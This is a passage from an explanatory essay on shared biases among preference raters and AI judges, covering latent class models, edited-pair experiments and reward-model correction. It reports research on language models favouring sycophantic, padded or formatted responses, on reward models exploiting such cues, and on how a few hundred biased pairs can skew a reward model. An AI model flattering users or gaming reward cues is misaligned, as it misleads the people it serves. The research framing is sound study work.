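| Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 33% | 42% | 25% | 80% |
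| No bias, easy and hard pairs | 39% | 31% | 30% | 77% |
| Length bias of 1.5, all pairs equally hard | 39% | 31% | 30% | 65% |

The first row shows the best fit of the Dawid–Skene model. A buyer with a thousand pairs could reject this fit, because the observed votes split 39–31–30. But the other two explanations fit perfectly, and adding raters from the same pool would not help the buyer choose between them.

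Recording which response is longer helps a little. The longer response wins 77% of the time, which rules out the second explanation if length and quality are unrelated. That explanation still works if the buyer's target gives the longer response a bonus of 1.5, as in the earlier case, because the longer response is then better by 2.5 on half the pairs and by 0.5 on the rest.

Suppose the buyer refits the Dawid–Skene model with the labels coded as "longer" and "shorter". The model finds two kinds of pair. Raters choose the longer response 92% of the time on the first kind and 62% of the time on the second. The model treats the shorter response as the better one in the second kind, so it estimates that raters are wrong on 62% of those labels. This estimate is correct in the running example, but the model would produce the same one if the longer response were always better and the raters had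 no bias, because it assigns a different true label to each kind of pair.

### Medical tests without a reference standard

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test without a perfect test to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out when two imperfect tests are enough. Two tests can give four combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination add up to one, so only three of the shares are independent. But there are five unknowns: the share of patients with the disease and, for each test, a false positive rate and a false negative rate.

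Giving both tests to a second population yields six independent numbers instead of three. It adds only one unknown, the share of people with the disease in that population, if each test's error rates are the same in both populations. We can then solve for all six unknowns if the disease is more common in one population than in the other and the two tests' errors are independent.

Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The figures agree well, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study. The agreement is a little surprising because both were skin tests on the arm, and Hui and Walter say that independence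 is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

Preference labels rarely meet these conditions. If the buyer shuffles the order of the responses, the first one is better half the time in every set of prompts, so a second set adds no information. Recording whether the rater chose the longer response, or the one written by a particular model, could avoid this problem, but raters from one pool who share a bias would still make related errors.

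Even when all the conditions hold, the equations have two solutions. In the second, everyone with the disease counts as healthy, everyone else counts as ill, and every correct result counts as an error. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than guessing. Starting the Dawid–Skene procedure from a majority vote has the same effect because it presumes that most raters are usually right, but this assumption is false for conflict pairs in the running example.

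Later researchers added terms to these models to allow for tests that err together. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the accuracy estimates, and that with few tests, measures of fit may not reveal which form is right. An NIH summary of this work, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, calls it "nearly impossible" in general to distinguish between the competing models. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, and few buyers collect more than ten labels per pair.

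### Why the estimates tend to flatter

These estimates usually overstate accuracy. In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (2008), Spencer explains that the model's hidden class is whatever two-way division best accounts for the test results, which need not be the division between people with and without the disease. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer finds that the estimated error rates are never higher than the true ones if the tests do no worse than chance against the hidden class and the truth has no further influence on the results once the hidden class is known.

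Spencer gives two examples in which researchers could check the model against a better source. In the first, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the second, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and the researchers looked up their official records.

| Test or question | Cases missed, estimated by the model | Cases missed, checked against the better source |
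|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 16% | 34% |
| Hearing test 2 | 24% | 38% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10% | 25% |
| Grades, "ever receive a D or F" | 2% | 26% |
| Grades, "unsatisfactory or failing" | 45% | 59% |
| Grades, "worst grade" | 1% | 25% |

The grades are the closer parallel to shared bias. About a quarter of the graduates with a D or F on record did not admit it when asked directly, and most of them presumably gave a consistent answer when asked for their worst grade. The model treated that consistency as accuracy, so it estimated that the two questions missed almost no one who had a D or F.

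The hearing data come from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007). Pepe and Janes derived explicit formulas for the three-test case and concluded that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when the tests are not independent.

The independence assumption can be useful even when it is wrong. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence still gave much better estimates than treating one imperfect test as perfect. A buyer who assumes the research team's own labels are all correct is treating an imperfect test as perfect.

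### Repeated inspections under a shared bias

In practice, a buyer often has a label already and must decide whether to trust it or pay for another opinion. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study this decision when a shared bias may be at work. In their model, a judge inspects the label and either supports it or objects. The probability of support is

σ(w + d) if the label is right, and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong.

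Here w measures how well the judge can tell right from wrong, and d measures how strongly the bias pushes towards the label. If the bias is inactive, d is zero. In the running example, a label that favours the longer response has w = 1 and d = 1.5.

A buyer who ignores the bias would add w to the log-odds that the label is right after each supporting opinion and subtract w after each objection. If the label is wrong but the bias favours it, judges support it more than half the time whenever d is greater than w. Yang and colleagues prove that the buyer's confidence in the wrong label then approaches 100% as the inspections continue. In the running example, judges support the wrong label 62% of the time, and 20 inspections raise the log-odds by 4.9 on average. An increase of that size would make a buyer who started out 70% sure of the wrong label 99.7% sure of it.

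A buyer who knows about the bias can avoid this false certainty but may still be unable to tell whether a label is correct. If d is exactly 2w, a wrong label that the bias favors gets support with probability σ(−w + 2w) = σ(w). A correct label that the bias doesn't affect gets support with the same probability, so no number of inspections can distinguish the two.

The inspections can still rule out the other two possibilities, a wrong label without the bias and a correct label with it. The buyer's belief that the label is right then settles at

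b₀(1 − ρ) / [b₀(1 − ρ) + (1 − b₀)ρ],

where b₀ is the initial probability that the label is right and ρ is the initial probability that the bias is active. If b₀ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the two remaining possibilities start with probabilities of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The belief settles at 0.49 / 0.58, or 0.84, and stays there. If ρ were 0.7 instead, it would settle at 0.5, so a long run of supporting opinions would leave the buyer less sure than before.

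d is unlikely to equal 2w exactly, but when the two are close, it is almost as hard to tell correct labels without the bias from wrong labels with it. In the running example, where d is 1.5w, judges support the correct labels 73% of the time and the wrong ones 62% of the time. A buyer who knew both figures exactly would still need about a hundred inspections, on average, to tell them apart with 20-to-1 evidence.

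### When a fresh label helps

The buyer can ask a different source for a new label instead of requesting another inspection. This can separate the two explanations only if the bias, relative to the ability to judge, is different for the new source. Yang and colleagues prove that when inspections are useless, a new label is also useless if its own d is twice its own w.

Suppose inspections have w = 1 and d = 2, and the new source is a slightly better judge, with w = 1.2. If its bias is also larger, at d = 2.4, it will agree with the existing label 77% of the time under both explanations. If its bias is only 0.8, it will agree 77% of the time when the label is right and 40% of the time when the label is wrong and the bias is active. About ten labels from this less biased source would provide as much evidence as the hundred inspections above. A more skilled rater therefore doesn't help if its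 bias grows along with its skill, but a rater with less of the bias can help a great deal even if it is no more skilled.

The buyer also needs to track how the two uncertainties are related. Suppose the label has a 50% chance of being right and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. If the label is probably either right without the bias or wrong with it, an inspection is nearly worthless and a fresh label is the better purchase. If the label is probably either wrong without the bias or right with it, an inspection is very informative, because judges will support the label 27% of the time when it is wrong without the bias and 95% of the time when it is right with it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the best first step differs between these two situations, with the same 50% odds in both.

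### How JABER performed

JABER keeps every combination of right or wrong label and active or inactive bias, and chooses the next step by calculating its expected cost several steps ahead. Yang and colleagues first tested it on judgments simulated from JABER's own model and gave it the strength of each bias, so the results show how well it can perform under ideal conditions.

Across 25 settings, JABER lowered the expected total cost by a modest 4.65% on average compared with a method that tracked the label and the bias separately. In another test, planning several steps ahead lowered the cost by 10% compared with planning one step ahead.

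In one setting where errors were expensive, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15% for a method that assumed independent judges. When errors were cheap, JABER accepted more wrong labels than that method, 26% against 22%, because further checks were not worth the cost.

Yang and colleagues then used real AI judges to check 40 factual claims from a public dataset called FEVER. The judges received a background note that could contain false information, which gave them a common source of error. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. It was published that day, so the initial label correctly marked the claim as refuted. But the note gave the date as 22 September, and an inspection and a new label were both wrong. JABER's estimated probability that the new label was correct reached 76%. It then sent the claim for arbitration to a different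 AI model, which looked up the evidence without seeing the note and restored the correct label.

JABER made no errors on the 40 claims and the method that assumed independence made one, a difference that could easily be luck. The method that tracked label and bias separately also made no errors, but it used 58 inspections, compared with 36 for JABER. A plan with the order of steps fixed in advance did exactly as well as JABER. Most importantly, JABER relied on outside information in two places. Yang and colleagues set its parameters using 16 other claims with known answers, and the arbitrator had evidence that the other judges lacked.

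Wrong parameters can lead to worse decisions. On a set of health questions, the calibration estimated that fresh labels were 73% accurate, but they were actually 80% accurate. JABER left every question unresolved. Unless replacement labels were expensive, replacing every label would have cost less.

LLMBar is a benchmark that compares AI judges' choices with human preferences. On its deliberately misleading pairs, follow-up judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Repeated inspection can therefore be nearly useless with real judges. It was more informative on another dataset, where judges rated the relevance of documents and correct labels got 17 percentage points more support than wrong ones.

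### Models that allow raters to err together

Analysts can drop the independence assumption and estimate how raters' errors are related. Yang and colleagues describe two recent methods for AI judges, whose errors often coincide. One uses an Ising model to estimate how strongly the verdicts of each pair of judges are related. The other, CARE, is designed to separate the quality of a response from other factors that influence several judges at once.

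These methods can keep a buyer from treating nearly identical judges as independent evidence. But they still have to work out how much of the judges' agreement comes from the right answer and how much comes from something else. In the running example, quality and length both make raters agree, and a buyer can't tell from the votes which of the two is the right answer.

There may also be too little data for the extra terms. Three raters' votes provide seven independent numbers, and the basic Dawid–Skene model for two possible labels already has seven unknowns, so adding even one term for dependence leaves more unknowns than numbers. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, met this problem with veterinary tests and note that the data then allow no unique estimate. Five raters provide 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, but a separate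 term for each of the ten pairs of raters under each true label would bring the unknowns to 31 and leave nothing to check the model against.

It is better to decide in advance which raters are likely to err together. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends doing this for medical tests, using knowledge of how each test works. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood, for example, will probably fail on the same patients. A buyer could similarly list which raters share instructions, an employer or an AI tool.

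Other models estimate the bias of whole groups of raters. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) studied toxicity labels on Wikipedia comments. On comments that both groups had labelled, native English speakers marked 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. Annotators over 30 marked 15.1% as toxic, and younger annotators 12.5%.

GroupAnno, the model by Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, describes each annotator's accuracy as an overall average, plus an adjustment for each demographic group, plus an individual difference. The group adjustments help with annotators who have labelled only a few items, because the model can use labels from others in the same groups. But estimation starts from the majority vote, which the researchers also used as the truth when they first tested whether groups differed. GroupAnno can therefore show that native speakers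 are stricter than non-native speakers, but it cannot detect that both groups are too strict, because the majority vote will then be too strict as well.

### What happens to the shared part in training

Ferrara and colleagues, who developed BA-DPO, proved that the reward can absorb the bias that raters share but not the differences between their biases. The votes determine only those differences, so they leave the shared bias unknown, even though it is the part that can reach the finished model.

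The votes reveal the differences between raters well. In the experiment with sixty simulated raters, the estimated biases correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the biases the researchers had planted. The estimates also predicted new votes as accurately as the true biases did.

BA-DPO removed most of the shared bias in that experiment because it began training from a reference model and, in effect, used that model's behavior as the standard. The reference model signed its responses with each group of names about equally often because the researchers had built the data that way. This balance was the correct result, but it came from the researchers' design and not from the votes.

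With real raters, the right standard is less clear. On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that ordinary DPO added. But Ferrara and colleagues had first trained the reference model on the responses that most raters preferred, and they acknowledge that the method keeps any bias the reference model already has, which would include any length bias from that training. A developer can set a different target, such as an average length, but has to decide what it should be.

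Methods that rely on disagreement between raters did much worse on the planted biases. Group-DRO, which reweights groups of raters during training, removed 4% to 18% of the shift. EM-DPO, which sorts raters into types and trains a model for each, put at least 54 of the 60 raters into one type and left the preference for women's names almost unchanged. All three classes of rater had that preference, so there was little disagreement for either method to use.

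### Adding a few known answers

A small amount of outside information can settle questions about accuracy that remain open even with thousands of votes. Albert and Dodd later studied medical tests in which a fraction of the patients also had a gold-standard result. According to NIH, even a small percentage of such results made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

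In the running example, two explanations fitted the votes perfectly, one with 77% accuracy and one with 65%. If the buyer audits 200 randomly chosen pairs against an independent standard, the estimate of a rater's accuracy will have a standard error of about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two. The buyer can still use the unaudited votes to see how each rater differs from the rest, which reduces the number of pairs to audit per rater.

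## Testing whether a feature of the responses sways raters

Votes alone cannot separate a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality, but the buyer can test for such a bias by editing the responses. The buyer first searches the existing labels for cues that predict which response wins, then edits responses so that only one cue changes and asks raters to choose between the two versions. The search needs no new votes but only finds cues that might sway raters, and the experiment can show whether they do.

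### Searching the labels

The simplest test compares chosen responses with rejected ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, did this with about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where people compare two chatbots' responses. The chosen responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of chosen responses and 32% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%.

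These comparisons take one feature at a time, although long responses also tend to contain more lists. Logistic regression considers the features together:

log-odds that A beats B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the difference between the two responses on one feature, for example +1 if only A has a list, −1 if only B has one, and 0 otherwise. Each α is the weight of that feature with the other features held fixed. In the running example, a regression on length alone gives a weight of 1.23, which is the log-odds of the longer response's 77% win rate. This estimate is lower than the true bias of 1.5 because the regression leaves out quality.

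An influential early analysis of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), looked for sycophancy. It used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

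Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Even so, moving from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 to the log-odds, and with a penalty of λ = 0.1 that would multiply the odds of the favoured response by 11.

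The effects of features that occur together are hard to separate. GPT-4 had labelled whether responses agreed with beliefs the user stated and whether they agreed with beliefs the user only implied. The regression couldn't reliably separate the effects of these two features, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect. In the extreme case, if every longer response also had headings, weights of 1.5 for length and 0 for headings would fit the labels exactly as well as 0.75 for each.

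### Cues that nobody suspected

A list of 23 features can only reveal cues that somebody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features instead. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's.
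2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes the win rate, holding the difference in length constant.

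They analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the larger effects. Community Alignment, like PRISM, consists of conversations about values, and the Reddit data come from users' votes on replies.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
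| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features explain a good part of the choices. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

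A search like this is sometimes enough to justify correcting the labels. On LMArena, most of the refusals that voters disliked were responses to toxic requests, and the response they chose instead was often unsafe. A buyer whose target includes safety can call those labels wrong without running an experiment. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% (guessing would score 25%), with no loss on the other tests.

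Automated searches try many features, so some will predict the labels by luck. To guard against this, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected pattern as a small program that returns true or false in *UNMASK*. They test the patterns on one part of the data, limiting the false discovery rate, and keep only those that also predict the labels in the rest. They built the method for text classifiers but also ran its search on the preference data in RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark.

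The choice of method also affects which preferences are found. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own and found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences with theirs. These included the votes against refusals on LMArena, which the written principles did not include.

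A search can find a preference for a feature only if the feature differs between the two responses in some pairs. If the two responses in every pair flatter the user equally, the labels contain no information about whether raters prefer flattery. The reward model will still score flattering responses if the language model produces them later, but nobody will have checked whether those scores make sense.

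### Why a predictive cue may not be a bias

Suppose the raters in the running example have no length bias, but the longer response is the better one in 80% of pairs. They will choose the longer response 64% of the time. Raters with a length bias of 0.7 would produce the same 64% if length and quality were unrelated. A regression of choices on length gives length the same weight for both groups of raters, though only the second group has a length bias.

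Adding a quality score to the regression would separate the two pools, but only if the score doesn't have the bias itself, and scores from the same raters probably do.

The sustainability result shows that a strong correlation can mislead. The drop of 34 points probably reflects annotators rejecting irrelevant answers, which is what a buyer would want, rather than a dislike of environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the prompts hadn't called for advice on sustainability, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. The correlation still deserves attention because a reward model could learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including on prompts where it matters.

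### Edited pairs

An experiment removes the ambiguity because the buyer decides which response has the cue. The buyer can run it as follows:

1. State the target, and work out from it how often an unbiased rater should choose the version with the cue.
2. Draw responses at random from the ordinary work.
3. Make two versions of each that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue.
4. Have somebody who doesn't know which result the buyer expects check that the content is the same.
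5. Show the two versions in random order, scattered among ordinary pairs.
6. Count how often raters choose the version with the cue.

In the running example, the two versions have the same quality, so q is 0 and the biased raters pick the longer one with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. Unbiased raters pick it 50% of the time. The result doesn't depend on raters disagreeing, so the test shows the full effect of a bias even when every rater has it.

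Taking the log-odds of 82% recovers the bias of 1.5, which the buyer can use to estimate how many choices the cue changes on ordinary pairs. The 82% isn't the dataset's error rate, because a cue sways fewer choices when one response is clearly better.

Testing with an edited pair still requires a target, but the target is easier to set. There is no general answer to whether longer answers are better, but we can usually tell whether a particular answer is better with three extra sentences. If those sentences repeat what the answer already explained, they waste the reader's time, and an unbiased rater should pick the longer version less than half the time. Fifty percent is then a lenient standard, and a pool that meets it may still have some bias.

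### Edits that change more than the cue

It is hard to change only one feature of a response. A language model asked to lengthen an answer will often add information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its length edits with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that the exercise should be aerobic, such as jogging or cycling, and last at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might find useful. If such details are worth 0.5 on the quality scale, unbiased raters will choose the longer version 62% of the time, and the buyer will find a bias that isn't there. If a clumsy edit instead makes the longer version read worse by 0.5, the rate at which biased raters choose it falls from 82% to 73%, and their bias looks smaller than it is.

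Rewriting can also change the polish of a text. Suppose a language model's rewriting adds 0.3 to a response's apparent quality, whatever the instruction. Unbiased raters would then prefer the rewritten version to the original 57% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues address this with a protocol called RATE, in which the model rewrites a response to add the cue, then rewrites the result to remove it. Raters compare the two rewritten versions. The model has rewritten both, so much of the added polish cancels out, but the second rewrite may not remove information that the first introduced.

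It helps to have something other than the model that edits a response check the edit. In *UNMASK*, GPT-4o removes a pattern from a text, a program checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the meaning relevant to the task is unchanged. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with a record of its earlier attempts. A buyer could use the same procedure and add a placebo, in which the model rewrites a response without changing the cue. If raters prefer the placebo version to the original, the rewriting itself appeals to them.

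Ravuru and Srivastava also show why the second step is worth doing. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" was associated with nearly triple the odds of the label "contradiction", but that didn't prove that any particular classifier used the word. When they edited the texts to test ten suspected patterns, they confirmed nine for one classifier and only six for another. In a test on the sentiment of movie reviews, they confirmed none. They studied trained classifiers, but with human raters too, a pattern in the data may not be a cause of the judgments.

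Some cues can't be edited without changing something else that matters to raters. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between a response that corrected the user and one that persuasively agreed. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The two responses differed in truth as well as in agreement, so they were closer to the conflict gold questions described earlier than to edited pairs. The researchers had also picked each sycophantic response as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore measured how often raters prefer a very persuasive falsehood to the truth, which matters for training but isn't quite the same as how much they like being agreed with.

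### Testing several cues together

A buyer who suspects that both length and headings sway raters can write four versions of each response: short and plain, short with headings, long and plain, and long with headings. Suppose raters prefer the longer version 82% of the time when only length differs, and the version with headings 73% of the time when only headings differ. These rates correspond to log-odds of about 1.5 and 1. If the two effects add in log-odds, raters should prefer the long version with headings to the short plain one 92% of the time, and the long plain version to the short one with headings 62% of the time.

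Results far from these predictions would mean that the cues interact. Raters might like headings in long answers and find them silly in short ones, and then a test on short answers alone would miss most of the effect. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report something similar for reward models trained on HH-RLHF. They gave the models measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and found that each had a weak effect alone but that their interactions influenced the predictions. Human raters may not combine cues the same way.

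### Raters who notice the test

Two nearly identical responses stand out among ordinary pairs. A rater who sees the same answer with and without padding can guess what the buyer is checking and may choose the version that seems more respectable. Even a rater who doesn't guess will focus on the difference, because there is nothing else to compare. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred structured responses more strongly in edited pairs than in ordinary training data, but preferred jargon less strongly. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

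The buyer can hide the test by never showing both versions to the same rater. Raters compare each version with a third, unrelated response to the same prompt. If that third response is as long as the short version but better by 1, the biased raters choose the short version over it 27% of the time and the long version 62% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of −1 and 0.5, which again differ by 1.5. Unbiased raters would choose each version 27% of the time. This comparison is noisier than a direct one, so it needs more judgments, but it looks like ordinary work to the raters.

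### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most thorough published use of edited pairs for preference data, although their main aim was to test models. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o wrote the answers and did the double rewriting.

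Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were crowdworkers from the United States and the United Kingdom with approval rates of at least 99%. They had to explain each choice and could judge at most three pairs per study. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, because that feature needed expertise. The team then tested four reward models and three large language models acting as judges.

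On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 13% for structure. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people split roughly evenly.

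To find the source of the models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The labels therefore favoured jargon fairly mildly, while models and people differed widely on the edited pairs. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

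In MultiPref, clearly longer responses won about 73% of the time, but people in this study rejected the longer version in about two thirds of pairs. Perhaps longer responses in ordinary data win because they contain more, and people dislike length that adds nothing. Or perhaps padding is easy to spot when the unpadded version sits next to it. The study can't show which explanation is right, but either way, a buyer who concluded from the win rate of long responses that raters like padding could be badly wrong.

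The human verdicts on single pairs are unreliable. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, and on 19 of the 85 sycophancy pairs. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous a quarter of the time, though the option to answer "tie" makes unanimity somewhat rarer. Even a model with perfect judgment would disagree with many majorities like these, so part of the 39.4% is noise. The overall rates are more reliable, because the longer version would very rarely win as few as 30 of 89 pairs if people were indifferent to length.

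There are also problems with two of the five edits. To make an answer less vague, GPT-4o had to go deeper into one aspect of the topic, so the two versions differed in content by design. For structure, the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery instead of the one for removing lists. This is probably a copying error, because an edit that left the lists in place would be unlikely to produce such a strong preference for structure.

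#### What the human majority cannot reveal

The 39.4% measures how far models depart from the human majority, so it cannot measure a bias that most people share. For example, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, a stronger lean than for any other feature, and the human majority chose it about equally often. By the study's measure, the models are therefore best calibrated on structure. But if the buyer's target gives no credit for turning a paragraph into a list, the same figures show a large bias that raters and models share.

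In the running example, a majority of three biased raters picks the longer of two equally good versions 91% of the time. A reward model that has learned their bias always picks the longer version, so it disagrees with the majority on 9% of pairs. A model with no length bias would choose at random and disagree on 50%, so judging the models by their agreement with the majority makes the biased one look far better.

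The solution is to compare the human choices themselves with the target. By that standard, the crowdworkers did well on length and jargon. The even split on sycophancy is harder to interpret, because the judges were reading flattery meant for someone else. The person being flattered may react differently, so tests of sycophancy should use raters' own questions and opinions where possible.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward models by adding the unwanted feature to rejected responses and training the models further on 500 to 1,000 of the resulting pairs per feature. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and nearly all of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, although both increases were within the margin of error. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection. Moving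 away from the human majority on structure is a failure only if the majority was right.

### How little biased data it takes

*From Lists to Emojis* tested how many biased labels it takes to bias a reward model. The researchers started with a public dataset of AI-labelled pairs and removed every pair containing the format under study. They then added pairs in which a response with the format was labelled better than the same response without it, trained a reward model on the mixture, and tested it on 200 edited pairs. The table shows how often each model scored the formatted version higher.

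| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88% | 77.5% |

A random audit of the labels would probably miss this. If the biased pairs make up 0.14% of the data, an audit of 400 pairs has a 57% chance of containing none of them. At 0.70%, it would contain about three. Even if the auditor marked all three labels as wrong, the estimated error rate would rise by less than one percentage point, well within the five-point margin of error.

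But the experiment makes reward models look more fragile than they usually are. The researchers had deleted all other evidence about the format, so the model could learn about it only from the added pairs. In a dataset where thousands of pairs differ in their use of lists, 500 biased pairs would be only part of the evidence. The effect of biased labels depends on their share of the pairs that differ on the cue, not their share of the whole dataset. Rare cues are therefore the most vulnerable to bias. Fewer than 1% of the Chatbot Arena responses contained an emoji, so a small group of raters who love emojis could determine whether a reward model favors responses with emojis.

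A better audit would therefore have the buyer first select the pairs in which only one response has the cue, then sample from those. If the cue is rare, the buyer may be able to check every such pair. The buyer can also test the finished reward model on edited pairs, which shows whether the model learned the bias, even if only a few labels caused it.

Deleting suspicious pairs is a poor remedy. When the researchers removed every pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the data, and the reward model trained on the rest did worse on general tests. They had more success with a model that splits its score into a quality part and a format part, then discards the format part. On the edited pairs, the preference for bold text dropped from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists dropped from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in general accuracy.

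### Correcting one cue can strengthen another

A rate close to 50% on the edited pairs suggests success only for the cue the developer set out to correct. *From Lists to Emojis* also tested a public reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several biases. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists, which the retraining had not addressed, rose from 68.5% to 84%.

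Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalising one cue generally risks making the language model rely more on another. Cues such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, and each is partly informative about quality. When a developer penalises one of them, training still rewards whatever continues to score well, which may include the others.

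In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty was responsible. But the experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the wrong answers, because the model may also have dropped words that helped it reach the right ones.

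Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and sycophancy when eight language models responded to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, although the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in their own training experiment.

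Removing the effect of length can also remove real information about quality. The unbiased raters, for example, chose the longer response 64% of the time because it was usually better. A developer who mistook this for bias would subtract the log-odds of that rate, 0.57, from the score of every longer response. The corrected model would then favour the shorter of two equally good responses, and would sometimes reject a longer one that included an important exception. This is a good reason to estimate the size of a correction from edited pairs rather than from a regression on ordinary labels. If the target gives length some value, the developer should remove only the part of the raters' preference for length that exceeds it.

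Lamparth and colleagues prove that retesting on a fixed set of pairs can't always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, whatever score is used and even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct cases in which the same corrected reward model, with the same test results, leads to different outcomes depending on which language model the developer then trains. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution or overcorrection.

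Their remedy is for the developer to train a language model briefly with the corrected reward model, or use it to pick the best of many responses, and then compare the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the results with those from before the correction. This can show that the reward model has substituted another feature for the corrected one only if someone measures that other feature.

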